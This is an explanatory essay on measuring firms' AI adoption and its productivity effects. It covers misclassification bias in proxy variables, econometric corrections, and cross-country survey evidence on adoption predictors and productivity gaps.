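Suppose 20 of 100 firms with big data use AI, compared with three of 100 firms without it. The gap in AI use is 0.17, about the same as in Hainsworth's adoption regression. If the true effect of AI on log productivity is 0.20, a 22% gain, AI raises the average by 0.040 in the first group and 0.006 in the second. The coefficient on big data, the proxy, is then 0.034, which a reader would take for a 3.5% gain from AI.

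With a standard error of 0.02, the margin of error is about 0.04, so a coefficient of 0.034 isn't statistically significant. If the true coefficient were 0.034, a study this precise would find a significant result only about 40% of the time. For the study to have an 80% chance of finding one, AI would have to raise productivity by about 39%, which is more than even the pooled comparison suggested.

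We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the effect of AI. Hainsworth's fixed-effects estimate has a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.03. Dividing by 0.17 gives AI effects between −0.29 and 0.17, or from a 25% fall in productivity to a 19% rise. The year-to-year estimate allows a rise of up to 27%. If the assumptions hold, these results count against very large gains but are compatible with substantial ones.

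The division scales the estimate and its standard error by the same number. This puts the uncertainty in the right units but doesn't strengthen the evidence, so a result that wasn't significant before still isn't.

Aigner (1973) described this shrinkage in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, showing that random mistakes in a yes/no variable pull its estimated effect towards zero. Estimates come out too small so often that Hausman called this tendency the "Iron Law of Econometrics". In the formula, the gap is 1 when the proxy identifies every firm correctly and zero when it does no better than chance. In the invented cloud example, where 32% of cloud buyers and 8% of other firms used AI, the gap is 0.24.

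### Is 0.17 the right gap?

The 0.17 comes from a regression that holds the other indicators constant, whereas the simplest fixed-effects regression includes only big data and firm and year effects. Without those controls, the gap in AI use between firms with and without big data must be larger. If the correlation of 0.31 refers to the 2019 sample, in which 11% of firms used AI, the gap is at least 0.19 whatever the share of firms with big data. If a fifth of firms had big data, the gap is 0.24, and a true effect of 0.20 would appear as 0.048, just large enough to be significant.

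A more serious problem is that both figures compare different firms in one year, while fixed effects rely on changes within firms. The relevant gap is how much more likely a firm was to start using AI if it also started using big data. Nobody can calculate this from the British survey, because it has no AI answers for 2015. This gap could be smaller than 0.17 if many firms buy location data for the first time with no plans for AI, or larger if firms often start using both as part of one project.

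Wrong answers also distort measured changes in adoption more than measured levels because, as Hausman explains, fixed effects usually remove more of the real variation than of the error. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 firms use big data in both years, another 50 start between the two years, and 3% of answers are wrong in each year. In the second year, 85% of the firms that report using big data really use it, but only 63% of the firms that appear to have started really did. Another 28 firms appear to have stopped, though none has.

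Copying the 2015 big-data answers forward weakens the estimate further. A firm that started using big data in 2016 isn't counted as a user until 2019, so the regression compares its fourth year of use with earlier years wrongly coded as non-use. If equal numbers of firms started in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the effect was immediate, the estimate would shrink to 62.5% of its proper size, from 0.034 to 0.021.

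Finally, analysing big data may affect productivity without any AI. If it has an effect of its own, δ, the formula becomes

proxy coefficient = β × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + δ.

A firm that has just bought sensors and hired people to study the readings may be less productive at first. If big data's own effect on productivity, δ, were −0.034, it would exactly hide the AI effect of 0.20. If δ were positive, part of any measured gain would come from big data. A coefficient near zero could therefore mean either that both effects are zero or that they cancel out.

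### When mistakes inflate the estimate

The shrinkage result assumes that the mistakes are non-differential, meaning that they are unrelated to productivity among firms with the same true AI use. This is hard to believe for a proxy like big data or cloud use, because the false positives are often modern, well-managed firms that would be productive anyway. Suppose AI has no effect, but good managers raise log productivity by 0.20, and 60% of firms with the proxy have good managers compared with 20% of the others. The proxy's coefficient will be 0.08, and a researcher who divides it by a gap of 0.17 to correct for shrinkage will enlarge the error, reporting an AI effect of 0.47, or 60%.

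The same problem can arise when a survey asks about AI directly. Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis (2017), in *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting*, show that an estimated treatment effect can have the wrong sign if people who fail to report the treatment have different outcomes from those who report it. In their example, if overweight recipients of food stamps are more likely to admit receiving them, the stamps can appear to cause obesity even when they reduce it.

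Suppose 20 of 100 firms use AI. Ten of those have a productivity index of 120 and ten have 80, so users average 100, while the 80 non-users average 104. But only the ten productive users know that they use AI and report it. The recorded users then average 120 and all other firms average about 101, so AI users appear to be about 19 points ahead when they are four points behind.

Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, study this problem in the method that compares the change in a group that adopts something with the change in a group that doesn't. Suppose AI raises productivity by 2% at the firms recorded as adopters. Half of the firms recorded as non-adopters also use AI and gain 10%, while the other half gain nothing. The recorded non-adopters gain 5% on average, so a study comparing the two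 groups would find that AI lowers productivity by three percentage points, even though it raised productivity at every firm that used it.

Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, add that misclassification can undermine the assumption behind this method, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. The assumption may hold for true adopters and non-adopters but fail for the recorded groups. If big-data firms were growing quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, counting them as AI adopters would introduce a difference in trends that a comparison based on actual AI use might not have.

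### What could correct the error?

Econometricians have developed several remedies for misclassified yes/no variables. All of them need information or assumptions that the proxy alone doesn't provide.

| Remedy | What it needs | Difficulty in the British data |
|---|---|---|
| Validation sample | The proxy and true AI use for some of the same firms, in a similar population and year | AI answers exist only for 2019, so they can't validate changes |
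| Bounds | Believable limits on the error rates | Wide limits leave even the sign of the effect open |
| Second indicator or instrument | A variable related to AI use, with errors unrelated to those of the proxy and no separate effect on productivity | Cloud use, IT training and big data tend to occur in the same firms |
| Model of the mistakes | One variable that predicts AI use but not productivity, and another that predicts misreporting | The study uses neither |

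Validation samples are the most direct remedy for misclassification. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates with classification error* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) shows how to correct regression coefficients without knowing which firms are misclassified. The researcher needs the true share of users and the probability of each recorded answer given the firm's true status. Another survey can supply both if its firms make similar mistakes.

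The gap depends on the true share of firms that use AI, so it changes as AI spreads. In the cloud example, the gap is 0.24 when 20% of firms use AI and 0.11 when 8% do, with the same error rates. A researcher who divides a coefficient from 2021 by a gap measured in 2025 will therefore underestimate the effect of AI by about half.

Researchers also need to choose carefully what they check a proxy against. Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, uses a language model to look for signs of AI use on more than three million firms' websites and checks the results against human coding and outside sources. Human coders who read the same pages can confirm that the model classified them correctly, but Gregory needs the outside sources to find AI use that a firm doesn't mention on its website.

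Validating some firms' answers and combining them with the other firms' unchecked answers doesn't remove the bias. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) derives the bias that remains when this mixed variable is the outcome of a regression. The British equivalent would be a regression with AI adoption as the outcome, where some firms' answers came from an auditor and the rest from the survey form.

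**Bounds** replace an exact correction with a range. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) uses earlier evidence on education to assume that at most a third of people who report a degree don't have one, and that everyone with a degree reports it. A productivity researcher could similarly assume that the gap in AI use is between 0.10 and 0.25. Hainsworth's confidence interval would then allow AI effects from a 39% fall to a 34% rise. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much help to anyone deciding whether to support AI adoption.

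Frazis and Loewenstein derive bounds from relatively weak assumptions in *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*. Researchers who have several data sources with different error rates can use Denteh and Kédagni's method to calculate a range without specifying those rates. A firm's survey answer, website and job adverts could be three such sources.

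A second indicator can help because two imperfect measures contain information about each other's mistakes. Mahajan (2006), in *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification*, proves that a researcher can use an additional variable correlated with the unobserved truth to recover the true relationship. But cloud use is a poor second measure alongside big data. Both flag large, well-equipped firms that don't use AI, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that a firm uses AI. Separate answers from a firm's IT manager and its chief executive would be closer to independent, since the two would make mistakes for different reasons.

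An instrument is a variable that changes AI use but has no other influence on productivity, such as a lottery that gives some firms free advice on AI. Researchers often use instruments to deal with measurement error, but the standard calculation overshoots when the mismeasured variable is yes/no. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno (2015), in *On Mis-measured Binary Regressors*, give the formula:

instrumental-variable estimate = β / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

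With the error rates from the cloud example, 42.5% and 20%, a true effect of 0.20 is estimated as 0.53, while the ordinary regression gives 0.048. The true effect lies between the two estimates, and researchers have used them as lower and upper bounds, but here the upper bound is eleven times the lower.

Haider and Stephens (2020), in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, show that the upper bound fails if the instrument also changes the error rates. Suppose the free advice raises AI use from 20% to 30% of firms, which raises average log productivity by 0.02. The advisers also persuade some firms that don't adopt AI to buy cloud services, so the false-positive rate rises from 42.5% to 55%. Cloud use then rises by 12.5 points, from 50% to 62.5%, and the supposed upper bound is 0.02/0.125 = 0.16, which is below the true effect of 0.20. Haider and Stephens's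 method for such cases needs an instrument with at least three values and a constant sum of the two error rates, so it wouldn't work here because the sum rises.

The fourth remedy is to **model the mistakes**. Nguimkeu and colleagues do this for surveys in which respondents sometimes fail to report something but almost never report it falsely. They suggest predicting the omissions from features of the interview, such as its length, its date or how many questions the respondent refused to answer. For AI, the respondent's job title might be a useful predictor. Negi and Negi likewise correct for errors in one direction only. Neither method suits the big-data variable, which misses some AI users and counts some non-users as users. A narrower item, such as machine learning applied to big data, would fit better, because most firms that tick it probably do use AI and the errors are mainly omissions.

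Even when every firm's AI use is recorded correctly, the comparison is biased if better managers both adopt AI and raise productivity. Correcting for this bias and mislabeled firms together is much harder than correcting for mislabeling alone. Mahajan proposed a solution, but DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno showed that the proof was wrong. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) offers another, which works even if the instrument is related to the labeling mistakes. It requires a further variable that predicts true AI use but has no direct effect on productivity. Asking the same firms the AI question repeatedly would not supply such a variable, but it would make the proxy unnecessary.

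## What do studies find when they measure AI directly and use the other indicators as predictors or controls?

When a survey asks about AI directly, researchers don't need data on cloud services and IT staff as a proxy for it. They can use the data to predict which firms adopt AI, or as controls when they compare the productivity of AI users and other firms.

Most of the results come from surveys taken before firms used generative AI widely. The French studies cover 2018 to 2020. By the start of 2026, more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, according to Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026).

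### Traits measured before adoption

Lo Turco and Sterlacchini (2026), in *Factors enhancing AI adoption by firms. Evidence from France*, studied firms that took part in two waves of the French ICT survey to see which traits in 2018 predicted first-time AI use in 2020. Firms were more likely to start using AI if they had data security systems, gave employees IT training or used their website to collect information about customers.

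These links varied between business functions and were most notable in administration and marketing. Firms that began using AI in marketing tended to have already sold online and used customer-relations software. In the authors' interpretation, firms first digitize their business information and then adopt AI. In the working-paper version, Lo Turco and Sterlacchini also followed firms that already used AI in the first wave and found that similar traits made them more likely to keep using it.

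Measuring the traits first matters because adopting AI can change them. Suppose that none of 100 firms uses AI in 2018 and that 20 of them train staff in IT. By 2020, four of those 20 have adopted AI (20%), and so have eight of the other 80 (10%). If adopting AI then leads four of those eight to start training, a survey taken only in 2020 would show AI use at eight of the 24 firms that train (33%) and four of the 76 that don't (5%). The gap would be 28 points instead of ten because the later survey includes training that resulted from AI.

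The earlier measurement rules out that error, but it doesn't show that training causes adoption. A manager who plans to introduce AI in 2020 may start training people in 2018. An ambitious manager may do both without either depending on the other. There is some evidence of such preparation in Denmark. In a forthcoming study, the economist Frederic Warzynski finds that firms there increased their share of technical specialists both before and after they adopted AI (summarised in Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*).

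The French design has two other weaknesses. It includes only firms sampled in both waves, which are more likely to be large. The EU's list of AI technologies was also introduced in the 2021 survey, which supplied the answers for 2020. If the earlier French question was less detailed, some firms that appear to be new adopters may already have been using AI and recognised it only when they saw the list.

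In *The role of human capital for AI adoption*, Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues try to estimate whether having more IT engineers causes firms to adopt predictive AI, rather than which comes first. In their sample of about 9,000 French firms, IT engineers made up 6.7% of the workforce at AI users and 1.66% at other firms. They conclude that raising a firm's share from 1.66% to 6.7% would make it more likely to adopt AI. According to Calvino and colleagues' summary, the link comes mainly from IT engineers who work in research and development. The usual yes/no survey question about IT specialists can't identify these engineers.

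### Traits measured at the same time

The broadest comparison of predictors covers 15 OECD countries. Calvino and colleagues wrote one statistical program, and experts in each country ran it on their own confidential survey data. The method is therefore the same across countries, but the survey questions and years (2017 to 2023) differ.

Each regression compares firms of the same size class and industry, and of the same age class where the data allow. For the countries with the fullest data, the table shows how many percentage points each trait adds to the probability of using AI. The last column shows the effect of using another tenth of the survey's other digital technologies, such as cloud services, resource-planning software or robots.

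| | Employs IT specialists | Trains other staff in IT | Uses a further tenth of the other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Denmark | 13.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Estonia | 9.4 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Canada | 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The Danish estimate for training and both Canadian estimates for staff are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Use of other technologies is the most consistent predictor and is clearly positively linked to AI use in every country that has the data. Calvino and colleagues cite McElheran and co-authors (2024) among the studies that also found that AI adopters were often more digitalised already.

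A coefficient also depends on the other variables in the regression. An earlier study, *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023), estimated that IT training added 3.7 points in Denmark. That regression included cloud use but not the share of all the other technologies. The estimate later fell to zero, possibly because the later regression added that share and firms that train their staff also tend to have more technology. The change of sample may also have contributed, since the later regression had only about a third as many observations.

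Education is a more consistent predictor than the survey's questions on IT staff. Calvino and colleagues could link the survey to records of individual employees in three countries. Each additional percentage point of graduates in a firm's workforce was associated with a higher probability of using AI, by 0.53 percentage points in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal. A Danish firm where 40% of employees are graduates would be about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm with 20%. The share of employees in technical occupations predicted AI use in Portugal but not in Denmark.

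All these traits describe roughly the same period as the AI answers, so they are subject to the same error as in the training example. In France, at least, both designs find a positive link between training and AI use. Training was associated with AI use in the 2018 data, and it preceded first use in Lo Turco and Sterlacchini's study.

### How far the productivity gap shrinks

The same two OECD projects used these indicators as controls. Their first regression relates the logarithm of turnover per employee to AI use, firm size, age and industry. The second adds whichever measures of IT skills, fast broadband and other technologies each country's survey contains. The table gives the results from Calvino and colleagues, converted from logarithms into percentages, for the ten countries where AI users were significantly more productive in the first regression. The last column gives the 95% confidence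 interval from the second regression.

| | Controls added | Gap before | Gap after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Other technologies | 36% | 22% | 8% to 38% |
| Canada | Specialists, training, broadband, other technologies | 20% | 6% | −8% to 22% |
| Denmark | Specialists, training, other technologies | 12% | 2% | −6% to 12% |
| Estonia | Specialists, training, broadband, other technologies | 19% | 7% | −10% to 26% |
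| France | Other technologies | 8% | 0% | −6% to 7% |
| Germany | Specialists, training, exporting | 8% | 3% | −4% to 11% |
| Italy | Other technologies | 17% | 7% | 1% to 14% |
| Korea | Other technologies | 19% | 2% | −5% to 9% |
| Netherlands | Specialists, training, broadband, other technologies | 18% | 1% | −3% to 6% |
| Portugal | Other technologies | 22% | 8% | −3% to 20% |

The Dutch result is the most informative because it has all four kinds of control and about 30,000 observations in both regressions. AI users had 18% higher turnover per employee than similar firms, but almost none of that difference remained when they were compared with firms that also had similar skills and equipment. In the second regression, firms with IT specialists were 15% more productive than those without.

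The gap stayed statistically significant only in Belgium and Italy. Calvino and colleagues emphasise this count, but it is a poor summary because the estimates vary in precision. Portugal's remaining gap is slightly larger than Italy's but less precisely estimated, because the Portuguese data have only a quarter as many observations. The French data rule out a remaining gap much above 7%, while the Estonian data are compatible with 26%.

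Comparing the two OECD studies shows the same problem. In 2023, Calvino and Fontanelli found that the gap survived the controls in Belgium and Denmark. Italy's estimate after controls was 8% and not significant, while the later study's was 7% and significant because it had twice as many Italian observations. Denmark's estimate changed for other reasons. In the earlier study, controlling for specialists and training reduced the Danish gap only from 9% to 6%. The later regression added other technologies, and the gap fell to 2%. But the number of observations also dropped from about 15,600 to 4,000 between the first and second regressions, so some of the fall may come from comparing a different set of firms.

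A control can shrink the productivity gap between AI users and other firms only if it is related to both AI use and productivity. In British data from 2023, firms where more than 80% of managers had a recognised management qualification were 50% more productive than firms where none did, but managers' qualifications didn't predict AI use. Controlling for these qualifications and for managers' university education barely changed the estimate for AI. The British data showed no significant gap to explain, though the confidence interval was wide, from 11% lower to 28% higher productivity for AI users.

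Turnover per employee is a crude measure of productivity. When Calvino and colleagues instead used value added per employee in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, the initial gaps between AI users and other firms tended to be smaller.

### Confounders, or part of how AI works?

Calvino and Fontanelli interpret the shrinking gap mainly as selection, meaning that the firms that adopted AI were already more digital and competitive. Under this interpretation, the indicators are confounders that influence both AI use and productivity, so the gap measured without controlling for them includes advantages that the firms already had.

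The other reading is that specialists and software are how AI raises productivity. A firm that adopts AI may need to hire people, reorganise its data and buy new systems before it gains anything. Controlling for these people and systems removes the gains that came through them from AI's estimated effect. In *Generative AI And Productivity*, Calvino and Criscuolo see at least some selection, but also argue that firms need complementary investments, which can take years, to benefit from AI.

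One year of data isn't enough to settle the question. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms use AI, and that the productivity index is 120 for firms with IT specialists and 100 for firms without them, whether or not they use AI.

| | 20 AI users | 80 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Have specialists now | 15 | 20 |
| Average productivity now | 115 | 105 |
| Had specialists before anyone used AI, if specialists are confounders | 15 | 20 |
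| Had specialists before anyone used AI, if AI led firms to hire them | 5 | 20 |

Suppose AI users are ten points ahead of non-users on average, but there is no gap among firms with specialists or among firms without them. A regression that controls for specialists then finds no effect of AI. That result is correct if the users already had their specialists before adopting AI. But if adopting AI led ten of the 20 users to hire specialists, and each of those ten gained 20 points as a result, AI raised the average across all users by ten points. In that case the original ten-point gap is the correct estimate, and controlling for specialists removes a real effect.

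The last two rows distinguish the cases. Controlling for the specialists a firm had before adoption, instead of those it has now, gives an estimate of zero in the first case and ten in the second. This requires yearly answers from the same firms, starting before they used AI. The OECD regressions use controls measured at about the same time as AI use.

AI may also work only in combination with skills. Suppose specialists add ten points on their own, and AI adds another ten only in firms that have specialists. With the same numbers of firms, a regression with one coefficient for AI and one for specialists would put AI's effect at 6.5 points, although AI added ten in some firms and nothing in the rest. Researchers can detect this by estimating AI's effect separately for firms with and without specialists. The most convincing test would be an experiment that randomly offered some firms AI, others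 training, a third group both, and a fourth neither. If AI and training work best together, the firms offered both would gain more than the sum of the gains in the AI-only and training-only groups.

Existing evidence makes selection likely for ordinary business software. In the French data for 2018, the "other technologies" were online sales, resource-planning software and customer-relations software. Few firms would have adopted these as a result of using AI. Similarly, few AI users in the American supplement of 2023–24 had bought cloud services because of AI.

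The case for using training as a control is weaker, since a fifth of those American firms had provided it because of AI. It is also weaker for specialists in Denmark, whose numbers rose around adoption. Big-data analysis is the most doubtful control. Calvino and colleagues count it among the other technologies where a survey covers it, but many firms that analyse big data do so with machine learning, so controlling for it can also remove part of AI use itself. In Korea, where the controls included big data, the productivity gap for AI fell from 19% to 2%. In a separate regression, firms with big data were still 23% more productive after controls.

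Errors in the AI answers can also shrink the gap. If the joinery gains from its chatbot but reports its cloud storage and not its AI, the regression attributes the gain to the storage. People probably answer questions about broadband or accounting software more accurately than questions about AI, which gives those controls an advantage in the regression unrelated to how useful each technology is.

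### Firms that buy AI and firms that build it

Most of these surveys don't distinguish between a purchased chatbot and a system developed by a firm's own engineers. The French survey does, so Calvino and Fontanelli could compare AI buyers with AI developers in 2018 in *AI Users Are Not All Alike*. Buyers were larger than other firms, but their use of other technology and their IT skills explained the difference. Developers were larger and younger even after the researchers controlled for both.

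The two groups also differ in productivity. Castellacci reports that in the 2026 version of the study, the productivity advantage of developers remains after controlling for selection, but the advantage of buyers does not. If only one AI user in five developed its own AI and gained 10%, and the others gained nothing, a survey that combined them would find an average gain of 2%. The cross-country averages could therefore be small even if AI made a large difference to a few firms.

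It makes sense that developers would gain more than buyers, since they can fit a system to their own data and processes, and competitors can't simply buy the same one. But developing AI also takes unusually capable engineers and managers, who would help a firm in many other ways, and a yes/no control for IT specialists captures little of this capability. The advantage developers keep after controls is therefore better evidence for an effect of AI than the buyers' is, but part of it probably still reflects that more capable firms are more likely to develop AI.

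The two groups also overlap. Castellacci cites a European study by Hoffreumon and co-authors in which buying and building AI tend to reinforce each other, so firms that buy AI also build it. Researchers who put each firm in only one group have to decide where to put firms that do both. The results also predate tools that let a firm adapt a purchased language model to its own documents, which make buying and building even harder to tell apart.

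### Following firms after they adopt

Warzynski's Danish study comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. He combined surveys from 2017 to 2021 with accounts and employee records. The share of firms using AI rose from 7% to 36% over that period. Over two years, value added per worker grew 3.7% more at early adopters than at other firms. Unlike the cross-country regressions, this comparison removes any lead that adopters already had, but it still includes the effects of anything else they started doing at the same time, including hiring specialists.

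He also estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's value added to its capital and labour, with AI use as an added input. The direct contribution of AI was about 3%. When he allowed AI to change the contribution of the other inputs, both technical and non-technical staff contributed significantly more at firms that used AI, while traditional capital contributed less. This supports the view that AI and skills work in combination, so a single coefficient for AI leaves out part of the gain.

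Adopting AI may lower some firms' productivity in the short term, with benefits coming later. Calvino and colleagues report that McElheran and co-authors (2025) found causal evidence of this pattern, which economists call a J-curve, for industrial AI and robotics. A firm pays for new systems and disrupts its routines immediately, but needs time to learn how to use the systems.

A J-curve would make comparisons from a single year hard to interpret while adoption is rising quickly. The EU rate rose from 8% to 20% in two years, so about 60% of users in 2025 had adopted AI within that period, if no firm had given it up. Suppose AI made these newcomers 5% less productive and longer-standing users 7.5% more productive. The average effect would be zero, since 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 7.5 = 0, even though every firm would eventually gain. A study could separate the two groups if it recorded when each firm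 adopted AI, but a yes/no question about current use doesn't provide that information.

Recent European results on AI and productivity are mixed. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a survey-based study of euro area firms that found no significant overall difference in productivity between AI users and non-users, although AI adopters in technology sectors were more likely to report higher productivity. Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* describes large productivity gains in medium-sized and large firms, but its adoption figure of about 36% for 2024 covers AI and big-data analytics together. If the productivity estimates use the same combined measure, they don't separate the gains from AI from those from big-data analytics.

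In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a report for the association of European chambers of commerce, Colajanni uses fixed effects and finds that AI adoption and labour productivity are positively related, most strongly for image recognition and process automation. Fixed effects don't control for new software or staff that arrive in the same year as the AI. To separate their effects from those of AI, researchers need dated records of each investment, which they can't get from survey questions about the present alone.
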